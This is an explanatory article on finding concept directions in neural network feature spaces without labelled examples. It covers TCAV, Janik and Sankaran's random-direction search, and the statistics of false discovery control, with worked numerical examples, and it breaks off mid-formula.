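# Discovering concepts in neural network feature spaces without user-specified examples

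## What is a concept direction, and why look for one without example images?

A neural network that classifies photographs works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training determines what those numbers represent, and interpretability researchers try to work out what that is. One standard method treats each list as a point in a space of many dimensions and looks for directions that match something a person could name, such as stripes, a wheel, the colour red, or French as opposed to English. Researchers usually find such a direction by starting from examples, such as a folder of striped pictures. In concept discovery without user-specified examples, they find the directions first and then work out what each one represents.

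### Cutting the network at one layer

Pick one layer and cut the network there. The part before the cut turns an input x into a vector z, the activation of x. The part after the cut turns z into one number for each class k, and a last step converts these numbers into probabilities p_k. Feature space is the vector space in which z lies, and it tends to be enormous. Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, worked on the image classifier GoogLeNet at a layer that produces a 19 by 19 grid with 528 numbers at every position, so one photograph becomes a point in 190,608 dimensions. (One can also treat each position on the grid as a point of its own, which gives 361 points per photograph in 528 dimensions.)

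A direction in this space is a vector v of length one. The dot product z · v gives an input's position along v, so we can sort photographs by it. We can also replace z with z + εv for some small ε, run the second half of the network on the result, and see how the outputs change. We call v a concept direction if inputs further along it have more of something a person could name.

The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that such directions exist. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the current use of the name to Elhage and colleagues, who claimed in 2022 that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, and *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) separates three versions. Applied to stripes,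 the first is that a flat boundary can separate the activations of striped things from the rest. The second is that adding stripes to any picture shifts its activation along the same line. The third is that vectors add up, so the vector for red plus the vector for striped gives the vector for something red and striped. The usual method checks for separation and then relies on a consistent shift, which separation does not guarantee.

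A direction may not even separate examples that have a concept from those that don't. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) describes a hypothetical network trained to tell tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart, but not told which animals have stripes. If the four species sit at the corners of a square in feature space, with tigers and zebras diagonally opposite, a straight line can separate any one species from the rest, but no straight line can separate the two striped species from the other two. The paper therefore represents a concept by a region of feature space. However, the square is two-dimensional, and the problem disappears if the four clusters do not lie in one plane.

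A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have dimensions, with some interference, when each feature is rarely active. This is called superposition, and it means that a layer may have more concept directions than dimensions.

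### From striped photographs to a score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method that most later work builds on or disputes. In their running example, the researchers test how much a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras.

The user first collects photographs of striped things, which need not be zebras, and a second set of random photographs. The first half of the network turns both sets into activations. A linear classifier trained on these activations finds a flat boundary that separates the striped photographs from the random ones. The vector at right angles to that boundary, pointing to the striped side and scaled to length one, is the concept activation vector (CAV). *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) lists several classifiers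 in use, including support vector machines and logistic regression. The simplest method trains no classifier and just subtracts the mean random activation from the mean striped activation.

The zebras enter only now. For each zebra photograph the user computes the sensitivity

S = ∇p_k(z) · v,

the gradient of the zebra probability at that photograph's activation, multiplied by the CAV. This is the rate at which the probability rises as z starts to move towards stripes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is above zero.

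(Kim and colleagues differentiate the logit, the raw class output before the conversion to probabilities, whereas Janik and Sankaran use p_k. The choice can change the sign of S. A small step towards stripes might raise the zebra logit and raise the tiger logit even more, and then the zebra probability falls.)

In a two-dimensional example, two striped photographs have activations (3, 5) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 4), and two random photographs have activations (0, 1) and (2, −1), with mean (1, 0). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the gradients for four zebra photographs. Its last column repeats the calculation for u = (0.8, −0.6), a direction perpendicular to v that was not derived from striped photographs.

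| Zebra photograph | Gradient of the zebra probability | S along v | S along u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| D | (0.1, −0.2) | −0.10 | 0.20 |

For photograph A the sum is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20, so a step of length 0.01 along v raises its zebra probability by about 0.002. Three of the four sensitivities along v are positive, so the TCAV score for v is 0.75. The score for u is 0.5. The score depends only on the sign of each S, not its size, so if S for photograph D were −5, the score for v would still be 0.75. Kim and colleagues note that the magnitudes could be used instead, but they keep the count because it is easy to read.

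Kim and colleagues tested whether a high TCAV score means that the network uses the concept, in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed whether it had relied on the image or the text. The TCAV scores closely matched these results for the two classes they report, cabs and cucumbers. The experiment is small, but few tests in this field have any ground truth.

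### Guarding against a meaningless CAV

The procedure always returns a vector. In a space with at least 99 dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any 100 points into any two groups, and a network layer can have 190,608 dimensions. A folder of unrelated photographs labelled "stripes" would therefore produce a CAV just as readily as a folder of photographs of real stripes, and that CAV would also have a TCAV score.

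Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, each time against a new batch of random photographs. A real concept should give similar scores across runs. They count the concept as related to the class if a two-sided t-test on the scores rejects a mean of 0.5, using half the usual threshold as a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses.

The 0.5 baseline is the score assumed for a meaningless concept. One can also measure that score directly by training CAVs to separate one random set of photographs from another, which is how later authors describe the test. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, define a concept as related to a class when its score differs significantly from the scores of such random concepts. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, train 30 CAVs per concept,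 compare their mean score with that of the random CAVs, and require a p-value below 0.01. They find that the random mean is often very close to 0.5. This is expected because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV, which changes the sign of every sensitivity and turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3. The scores therefore average 0.5, although a single random CAV can score far from that.

The test does catch errors. At one layer of GoogLeNet, the "dotted" concept scored high for zebras, which are striped, and Kim and colleagues discarded it because it failed the test.

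A concept can pass the test even if it hardly matters. With 500 runs whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of the mean is about 0.0045, so a mean score of 0.52 passes easily. Wenkmann and Garreau also warn that a user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They show that using more random photographs makes the CAV more stable, with its variance falling roughly in inverse proportion to their number. But this often does little to stabilize the score, because some photographs have a sensitivity near zero that keeps changing sign. Averaging the score over several runs stabilizes it more effectively.

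The test uses the same striped photographs in every run, so it only measures the effect of changing the random batches. Another person's striped photographs might give a different direction. The test also doesn't check whether the label is accurate. Nicolson and colleagues show that a CAV can be entangled, meaning that a vector labelled "striped" may also encode "red", and that the choice of negative photographs can change what a CAV represents.

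### What the examples cost

Collecting examples for a single concept takes little work. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine to find that "arms" mattered for the class "dumbbell". Concepts in Broden, a widely used labelled collection, have about 50 examples on average, by Wenkmann and Garreau's count. The *TCAV Image* tutorial for the software library Captum uses 120 images each for striped, zigzagged and dotted, plus four random sets of the same size. But the work grows with every concept, and search engines are less useful in specialised fields. Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, where the concepts include microaneurysms, and collecting examples of those requires someone who can recognise them in a photograph of a retina.

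Labour is a smaller problem than the risk of missing important concepts. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, point out that the list of concepts one might test is endless, that people may pick the wrong ones, and that a method which can only test concepts somebody has already identified and labelled will discover very little. Their own method, which clusters pieces of images, found that the most important concept for the class "basketball" in the network they studied was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked. A user who tested only "ball", "hoop" and "court" would have received usable scores for all three without learning that jerseys mattered.

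Those scores would not have revealed the gap, either. Yeh and colleagues stress that TCAV shows whether a concept is related to a prediction but cannot show that the tested concepts account for it. In their extreme example, a model has m inputs, each a fair coin flip, and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Someone who knows m − 1 of the inputs can still predict the output no better than by guessing. Real classifiers are less extreme, but a long list of significant concepts is no evidence that the main one is on it.

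### Exploring and confirming

TCAV is a tool for confirming: a user names a concept, collects examples of it and tests that concept. Exploring means searching through many unnamed candidate directions for a few that may deserve a closer look. Janik and Sankaran borrow this distinction from data analysis and claim only that their own search offers "weak identification across a range of potential concepts", not verification of a concept defined in advance.

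Exploration can suggest a concept that a later test confirms. Before TCAV existed, researchers at Google generated pictures to match what parts of a network respond to, and the picture for "dumbbell" included an arm. This suggested that the network associated dumbbells with arms. Kim and colleagues later collected pictures of arms and used TCAV to confirm the association with a numerical score.

Searching for concepts also requires a different standard of evidence from testing one chosen in advance. A test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of passing a meaningless concept, so screening 500 meaningless directions this way will pass about 25 of them. A direction found by a search is therefore a hypothesis. To confirm it, a researcher still has to say what concept it represents, collect examples of that concept and run a test on fresh data. Searching without examples postpones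 the collection and, if the search works well, limits it to a few candidates.

According to Janik and Sankaran, such a search needs a way to propose directions, for instance by drawing them at random, and a way to evaluate them. The sensitivity S can be used for evaluation unchanged, since its formula accepts any direction v. Someone also has to name the direction, a requirement that hardly arises in TCAV because the person who chose the example images also labelled them.

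Kim and colleagues checked their CAVs with two methods that can also be used to name directions. They sorted photographs by how closely their activations line up with the CAV, and they generated images that push the activation as far along the CAV as possible. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. That result is easy to interpret if you know the direction came from pictures of chief executives, but harder without a label. Janik and Sankaran picked a direction by hand that scored high for the class "flagpole", and the pictures lying along it included ships' masts and the supporting pillars of bridges. A person has to decide whether that direction represents poles, anything tall and thin, or some mixture with no word for it.

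## How does a search by random draws work?

Janik and Sankaran first presented their search in 2019, at a workshop of the data-mining conference KDD. They borrow the idea from genetics. To find the genes behind a disease, researchers test thousands, expect almost all to be irrelevant, and follow up on the few that stand out. Janik and Sankaran propose doing the same with randomly drawn directions in feature space.

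### The algorithm

For one class, such as zebras, the search goes as follows.

1. Draw J directions, each equally likely to point anywhere in feature space.
2. For every input, compute the gradient of the class's probability at that input's activation.
3. Take the dot product of every gradient with every direction. Each result is the sensitivity S of one input to one direction.
4. Summarise the sensitivities along each direction as a single number, such as the TCAV score or the standard deviation.
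5. Keep the directions whose number is unusual for a random direction.

A search can draw a direction uniformly by taking one number from a standard normal distribution for each dimension and dividing the resulting vector by its length. This method favours no direction because the vector's probability density before the division depends only on its length. Drawing each coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1 instead would favour directions towards the corners of a cube, because the cube extends further towards its corners than towards its faces.

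Suppose feature space has two dimensions and we draw −0.5 and 1.2 from the normal distribution. Dividing this vector by its length, 1.3, gives a direction of roughly (−0.38, 0.92). For the four zebra photographs in the earlier table, the sensitivities are 0.02, 0.24, 0.22 and −0.22. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75, the same as for the direction computed from striped photographs. A high score is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the last step needs a statistical comparison with the scores that random directions usually get.

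Most of the computation goes into the gradients, since each one requires a forward and backward pass through the part of the network after the cut. But a gradient depends only on the input and the class, so the same gradients can be reused for every direction, and each further direction takes one dot product per input. TCAV can reuse its gradients too, but it also has to train hundreds of classifiers per concept, while the random search trains none. For 500 photographs of one class at the GoogLeNet layer with 190,608 dimensions, the gradients contain about 95 million numbers. Testing 500 directions then takes about 48 billion multiplications, which a graphics card can do in seconds. Each draw also covers the opposite direction without further dot products, because the results are the same with every sign reversed.

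The search may need a great many draws because a uniform draw rarely points towards a dense region of feature space, so it matters that each draw takes little computation. Janik and Sankaran drew only 500 directions, using simulated data and a network with a 20-dimensional feature space.

### Why would a random direction mean anything?

Each number in an activation belongs to one unit, or neuron, of the network. Researchers often interpret a unit by looking at the inputs that give it the highest values. Each unit is also a direction, along one axis of feature space, so researchers can interpret a random direction v the same way, by finding the inputs with the largest z · v.

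Szegedy and colleagues compared individual units with random directions in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). In a network trained on handwritten digits, one unit picked out digits with a round stroke at the bottom and another picked out diagonal straight strokes. Random directions gave groups that looked just as coherent, such as digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that individual units were no more meaningful than random combinations of them. If that were true in general, almost any draw would give something a person could describe, and the search would only have to find the draws that matter to the class.

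But people are good at finding something in common between unrelated things. The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised this objection in his slides *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. He mentions an experiment where people found themes in random lists of words, one of them "related to motel service". He asks how much meaning people would find in an equally large random collection of images. That comparison would show how much of the coherence came from the network.

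Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran this kind of comparison on text in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They used the 768 numbers that the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google, produces for each sentence. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set was the top ten for a unit, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. The table gives the share of sets in which they found a pattern.

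| Origin of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Shalizi's suspicion was partly right, because at least one annotator found a pattern in about half of the random sets. Random directions still did far better than the random sets, and as well as units. The samples are small, but this result agrees with Szegedy and colleagues.

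Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, got a different answer by scoring directions automatically. They used Broden, the labelled image collection, which marks where each of 1,197 concepts appears. For each unit, they highlighted the parts of the images where its value was in the top 0.5 per cent. Then, for each concept, they divided the overlap between the highlighted and labelled areas by the total area covered by either. A unit with a ratio above 0.04 counted as a detector of that concept. This threshold is low, since two areas of equal size pass if about 8 per cent of each overlaps the other.

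They applied this test to a layer with 256 units in AlexNet, an image classifier trained to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. They then rotated the axes of feature space at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 units, and ran the test again. Each rotated axis, taken on its own, is a direction drawn uniformly at random. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and it fell less when the rotation was only partial.

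The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it and produce the same outputs. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also tested whether a network could learn from rotated features in a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. Retraining the upper layers of an AlexNet raised its image classification accuracy from 50.3 per cent to 51.9 per cent without a rotation and to 51.7 per cent with one. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, and the number of detectable concepts fell in both.

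The 80 per cent figure is based on the number of distinct concepts detected, so ten directions that all detect sky count as one. It does not measure the share of random directions that are meaningful, and it leaves out any concept missing from Broden. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that units are no more meaningful than random directions, at least in this network.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies judged a direction. Szegedy and Bolukbasi looked only at the inputs with the highest values along it, whereas Bau and colleagues used the whole collection. Zhou and colleagues show a mixed direction for "head" whose top image patches look consistent but which overlaps poorly with the labelled heads over the full collection. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which studies GoogLeNet, reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less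 often than units do. The random directions it shows were hand-picked for being interpretable.

Even if units do better than random draws, inspecting only the units would miss any meaningful direction that doesn't line up with one. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* that superposition should produce such directions. Random draws can in principle reach them, although nothing steers the draws towards them.

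The rotation experiment also provides little evidence about a draw in 190,608 dimensions, because Bau and colleagues used the same mixture of units at every position in the image. At Janik and Sankaran's GoogLeNet layer, a uniform draw gives each of the 361 positions its own random mixture. It would be surprising if such a direction responded to a flagpole wherever it appeared in the image.

### Steering an arrow by hand

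Janik and Sankaran's other proposal lets the user choose the direction. Their tool first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. It plots every photograph as a point along two of these directions. The user picks a class and turns an arrow in the middle of the plot. Photographs of that class turn blue if their sensitivity to the arrow's direction is positive and red if it is negative. Two dashed lines mark a wedge of adjustable width around the arrow, and the tool shows representative photographs from inside it.

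Yeh and colleagues describe Janik and Sankaran's method as a display of random directions that users can rotate and label. In Janik and Sankaran's own account, the user sets the direction and nothing is random. The method's main attraction, as Yeh and colleagues note, is that a person only has to recognise and name a concept, which takes much less work than collecting examples of it.

The demonstration used GoogLeNet's mixed4d layer, which has 190,608 dimensions. Janik and Sankaran took 25,000 photographs, 500 from each of 50 classes, from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. When they pointed the arrow towards the flagpole photographs, the flagpoles turned dark blue, and the pictures along the arrow included the masts and bridge pillars mentioned earlier. With another arrow, the flagpoles turned red, and the pictures along it had no evident likeness.

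Janik and Sankaran call the red direction irrelevant to flagpoles, which seems wrong. An irrelevant direction would have sensitivities close to zero. If the sensitivities are strongly negative, a step in the opposite direction raises the flagpole output.

A more serious weakness is that the plot shows very little of feature space. The first PCA axis accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance in the activations. No later axis can account for more, so a plot of two axes shows at most about 4 per cent. Janik and Sankaran also computed the axes from only 600 photographs, three from each of the 200 classes, and 600 points can vary along at most 599 perpendicular directions.

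To stay responsive, the tool stores only a projection of each gradient. The paper describes this as an approximation, but if the gradients and the photographs use the same two axes, it does not change the arrow's own score, because the discarded part of the gradient is perpendicular to the arrow and adds nothing to the dot product. Projecting the photographs is a bigger problem. Two photographs can be close together in the plot but far apart in feature space, and one inside the wedge can be almost perpendicular to the arrow in the full feature space. The user also cannot turn the arrow out of the plane, so most directions cannot be selected.

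Janik and Sankaran recognise that two axes may not be enough. They suggest showing more axes in linked plots, or trying smaller networks, especially ones with a narrow middle layer. They also suggest calculating scores for many directions beforehand and marking them on the plot, so the user knows where to point the arrow.

The GoogLeNet demonstration therefore didn't test random draws, and no well-known later study uses uniform draws to discover concepts in a large network, though a less visible one may exist. Yeh and colleagues' review cites only Janik and Sankaran's paper for this approach. Later studies that use random directions usually do so to compare other directions with them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* compares them with units, and *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* uses random perturbations as a baseline for judging how much other directions affect a language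 model's output.

### Naming a direction by its top inputs

A direction that passes the screening is still only a list of numbers. To name it, a person sorts the inputs by how far they lie along it, looks at the top ten or so, and writes down what those inputs have in common. This requires no labelled examples, because any collection of inputs will do.

How far an input lies along a direction is commonly measured by dot product or by angle, and the two can give different lists. Take the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and two inputs with activations (10, 0) and (3, 4). Their dot products with v are 6 and 5, so the first input ranks higher. Ranking by angle reverses the order, because (3, 4) points exactly along v and (10, 0) is about 53 degrees away from it. The dot product favours inputs with large activations, whereas the angle ignores size. Bolukbasi and colleagues use the dot product. Janik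 and Sankaran's wedge uses the angle, though only as it appears in the plot.

The search keeps a direction v because of its sensitivities, but the direction's name comes from the inputs whose activations lie furthest along v. A step along v could raise the flagpole output even if the photographs furthest along v all show beaches, and then "beach" would be a poor explanation of why the direction matters.

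The name can also depend on the collection of inputs. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the top sentences for unit 221 of BERT's final layer in several datasets. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, while the top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Sentences from novels suggested a third pattern, with characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across four datasets, the units they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each, and random directions were just as prone to showing different patterns in different datasets.

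They give two main reasons, apart from annotator mistakes. The datasets occupy such different parts of feature space that a linear classifier can separate them with high accuracy. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours and to resemble each other. The top ten can therefore share a theme even if the direction does not track that theme anywhere else. Janik and Sankaran's flagpole direction could have a similar problem, since its top photographs came from only 50 classes, and another collection might suggest a different name.

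Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking a name on several datasets. One can also look at the whole length of a direction instead of just its end. If the direction stands for a concept, the concept should become steadily more common further along it. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by counting how often particular words, or pieces of words, occur at different points along a unit's direction. Within a single dataset, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs, but only 7.4 per cent did so in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages.

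## How can a real finding be told from a lucky draw?

A test at the 5 per cent level passes about 25 out of 500 irrelevant directions by chance. Lucky draws can outnumber real findings even when some directions matter. If 10 of 500 directions matter to the class and all 10 pass, about 24 of the other 490 also pass, so roughly 70 per cent of the findings are false.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so each direction needs a p-value of 0.05/500 = 0.0001 or less. This keeps the chance of one or more false findings below 5 per cent, but the test misses many weaker effects. Someone who plans to look at every finding can tolerate a few false ones. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, therefore proposed controlling the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false findings among all findings. When every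 direction is worthless, any finding is false, so the FDR equals the chance of making any finding. When some directions are real, the FDR is lower than the chance of at least one false finding, so controlling it is less strict.

### From random directions to p-values

To judge a candidate direction, Janik and Sankaran draw J′ further directions uniformly and compute their TCAV scores. These scores form the reference null, the distribution of scores expected from directions that carry no concept. The candidate's p-value is the share of reference directions that score at least as high as it does. If 12 of 1,000 reference directions score at least that high, the p-value is 0.012.

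The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values of all J candidates from smallest to largest and compares the j-th smallest with jα/J, where α is the FDR the user will accept. The last candidate whose p-value is at or below its threshold counts as a finding, as does every candidate before it in the list. The table shows ten invented p-values with α = 0.05.

| Rank j | p-value | Threshold jα/J | Estimated false share if the list ends here |
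|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 4.8% |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | 6.8% |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.035 | 31% |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.040 | 51% |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.045 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.050 | 88% |

The fifth p-value is the last to meet its threshold, so the procedure accepts the first five findings, even though the third and fourth miss their own thresholds. Bonferroni would accept only the first, and an uncorrected 5 per cent test would accept six.

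The last column shows how the rule works. If all ten candidates were worthless, an average of 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 of them would have a p-value of 0.024 or less. Five candidates do, so the estimated share of false findings among those five is 0.24/5, or 4.8 per cent. The procedure picks the longest list for which this estimate is no higher than α.

Janik and Sankaran write that the procedure keeps the proportion of false discoveries below α, but it guarantees this only on average over many searches. The proportion in any one search can be higher, and a single false finding in a list of five makes it 20 per cent.

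### How many reference directions does a test need?

If no reference direction scores as high as the candidate, Janik and Sankaran's formula gives a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain why this is a mistake in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. A worthless candidate has a 1 in J′ + 1 chance of beating all J′ reference draws, and its p-value of zero then passes any threshold. In their genetics example, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple testing removes them.

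Suppose a concept search compares 500 candidates with one shared set of 500 reference directions, and all 1,000 directions are worthless. Half the time, a candidate has the highest score. Its p-value is then zero because no reference direction scores as high, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure counts it as a finding. The true FDR is therefore at least 50 per cent instead of 5. Phipson and Smyth correct this by adding one to both counts, so if b of the J′ reference directions score at least as high as a candidate, its p-value is (b + 1)/(J′ + 1).

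With the correction, a small reference set has the opposite problem, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(J′ + 1) rather than zero. For a single direction out of 500 to qualify, its p-value must be 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 reference directions. With 500 reference directions, the smallest p-value is about 0.002, so Benjamini–Hochberg declares either at least 20 candidates significant or none.

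A search can use the same 9,999 reference directions for all 500 candidates. Bates, Candès and colleagues proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that sharing reference directions preserves the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee if the scores have no ties. Sharing makes the p-values dependent, because a set that happens to contain unusually high scores raises every candidate's p-value, but the procedure tolerates this kind of positive dependence. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) includes the result. Janik and Sankaran believed that the dependence would void the guarantee and that each candidate therefore needs its own reference directions. For 500 candidates, that would mean scoring about five million directions, which is nearly 500 times as much work.

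The guarantee is still an average over reference sets, and a user with an unlucky set gets worse results. Bates and colleagues calculate that with 100 reference scores, a test at the 10 per cent level has a real chance of passing more than 15 per cent of null candidates. With 1,600 scores, it is very unlikely to pass more than 12 per cent. At the 1 per cent level, though, it is still quite possible for a test with 1,600 scores to pass more than 1.5 per cent. Small p-values matter most in a screening, so the reference set should be large. Sharing a reference set among candidates is also unsafe for some tests. Fisher's method combines many p-values to check whether there is any effect, and with three times as many candidates as reference scores, its 5 per cent test gives a false alarm about 20 per cent of the time.

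All the candidates are also scored on the same photographs, but the scores of uniform draws are still independent, because once the photographs are fixed, each score depends only on its own direction, and the directions are independent. A different set of zebra photographs could still change many scores at once. Candidates from other methods may resemble one another and so have correlated scores. *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model* (Efron, 2008) simulated correlated tests with a target FDR of 10 per cent. The share of findings that were false averaged 9.1 per cent over 1,000 runs, but it averaged 29 per cent in the runs with the widest spread of central scores and 3 per cent in those with the narrowest.

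### Candidates from the same distribution as the null

Janik and Sankaran draw both their candidates and their reference directions uniformly, so their p-values can't show whether any direction carries a concept, no matter how many reference directions they use. If 1 per cent of all directions carry a concept, about 1 per cent of the reference directions will too. The top 1 per cent of candidates will then have p-values of around 0.01, just as they would if no direction carried a concept.

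Every candidate is thus drawn from the null distribution by construction. With corrected p-values and α = 0.05, the procedure would report nothing in at least 95 per cent of searches, however many concept directions the layer has. In the remaining searches, it would report candidates that passed the test by chance.

The genetic studies that inspired the method avoid this problem. Geneticists get a null by shuffling the labels "patient" and "healthy", which destroys any real link between gene and disease, rather than by using other genes. Random directions can be a useful reference set when the candidates come from somewhere else, such as a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to rebuild each activation from a few learned directions), because the comparison shows whether the candidates score higher than random directions.

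### When every photograph agrees

The TCAV score causes a further difficulty because it uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose feature space has two dimensions and the zebra gradients fill a wedge reaching 15 degrees to either side of north. Any direction within 75 degrees of north is less than 90 degrees from every gradient, so its sensitivity is positive for every zebra. These directions cover 150 of the 360 degrees, which means 42 per cent of directions drawn uniformly at random score exactly 1. Another 42 per cent score exactly 0. A direction 70 degrees from north gets the same score as north, although north raises the zebra probability fastest on average.

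Janik and Sankaran noticed that some directions have positive sensitivities for a whole class and concluded that "the corresponding p-value must be zero". This contradicts their formula, which counts reference directions that score at least as high, including ties. In the example, 42 per cent of reference directions also score 1, so the p-value is about 0.42. It would be zero only if no reference direction scored 1.

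If the formula counted only strictly higher scores, all the directions scoring 1 would have a p-value of zero, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would accept 42 per cent of the candidates as findings. When ties are included, no direction can have a p-value below about 0.42, and the procedure accepts none. Either way, the score does not separate the best direction from hundreds of mediocre ones, so Janik and Sankaran were right to look for another. They chose the standard deviation of the sensitivities, which depends on their size as well as their sign.

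### The local false discovery rate

They also replaced the p-values with the local false discovery rate, the estimated probability that a candidate with a given score s is a false finding:

fdr(s) = π₀ f₀(s) / f(s).

Here π₀ is the share of candidates that are null, f₀ is the density of scores among null candidates, and f is the density among all candidates. Efron illustrates the formula with a comparison of 6,033 genes between men with and without prostate cancer. Each gene's score should follow a standard normal distribution if the gene has no link to the disease. Seventeen genes scored between 3.1 and 3.3, where 2.68 would be expected if no gene were linked to the disease. The estimated local false discovery rate is 2.68/17, or 0.16, so about one in six of these genes is probably a false finding.

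A histogram of all the scores gives an estimate of the density f, but f₀ is harder to estimate. Efron assumes that at least 90 per cent of candidates are null and that most scores near the centre of the histogram come from null candidates. He fits a normal curve to the central peak and extends it into the tails. If the tails contain many more candidates than the curve predicts, some of those candidates are probably not null.

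The number of findings can depend heavily on the choice of null. In a study of breast cancer genes, Benjamini–Hochberg gave 107 findings with the theoretical null and none with the null fitted to the central peak. In an HIV study, the fitted null raised the number from 22 to 180. The data alone cannot show which null is right, because a researcher could always widen the null to account for some of the real effects. Fitting the null also makes the estimates less precise, with standard errors two or three times as large near the usual cut-off.

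Efron reports candidates with a local false discovery rate (FDR) of 0.2 or less. If at least 90 per cent of candidates are null, a score that meets this threshold must be at least 36 times as likely for a real effect as for a null one. He estimates that the corresponding ratio for a single conventional test is about 3. If the estimated local rates are accurate, a list of all candidates with a local rate below α also meets an FDR target of α, because the average local rate in the list is below α.

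Whether it is reasonable to assume that most random directions are null depends on what null means. If a null direction is one in which people see no pattern, hardly any of the random directions in Bolukbasi and colleagues' test on BERT were null, because at least one annotator found a pattern in the top sentences for each. Janik and Sankaran's score instead measures a direction's effect on a class, so their null directions are those with an unremarkable effect on it.

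### The simulated experiment

Janik and Sankaran tested this version of the search on an artificial problem where they could draw the answer. They placed 2,000 points at random in a square running from −1 to 1 on each axis. Class 1 consists of the points within 0.25 of the centre, a circle covering about 5 per cent of the square. Outside that circle, points below the horizontal axis belong to class 0 and points above it to class 2. Classes 0 and 2 therefore meet along a horizontal line, and class 1 has a circular boundary.

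They trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 units until it made almost no errors on these points. They then drew 500 directions in the hidden layer's 20-dimensional feature space and computed the sensitivity of each class's probability to each direction at all 2,000 points. The score for each direction and class was the standard deviation of its 2,000 sensitivities. They used the local false discovery rate to pick out the directions with unusual scores.

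To interpret the directions the method had picked, Janik and Sankaran translated each one back into the square. Every hidden unit responds most strongly to movement in one direction across the square, and a direction in feature space is a weighted mixture of units, so they combined the units' directions using the same weights. For classes 0 and 2, the flagged directions were mostly vertical, which is the way to cross the boundary between them. For class 1, the flagged directions varied, and some were close to horizontal. Janik and Sankaran count this as qualitative support for the method and admit that the setting is simple. They report neither the number of flagged directions nor an error rate, so the experiment does not show whether the FDR was under control.

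In a second test, Janik and Sankaran fixed one direction, the axis of the first hidden unit, and grouped the points into clusters. The sensitivities varied most in clusters near the class boundaries, but they varied less along the parts of a boundary far from the line where that unit switches on. Janik and Sankaran suggest using this pattern to find inputs near a decision boundary where a given concept matters.

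Both results follow largely from the way the network computes its probabilities. Its output layer gives each class k a weight vector w_k, takes the dot product with z, adds a constant, and converts the results into probabilities. The gradient of p_k is then

∇p_k = p_k Σⱼ pⱼ (w_k − wⱼ),

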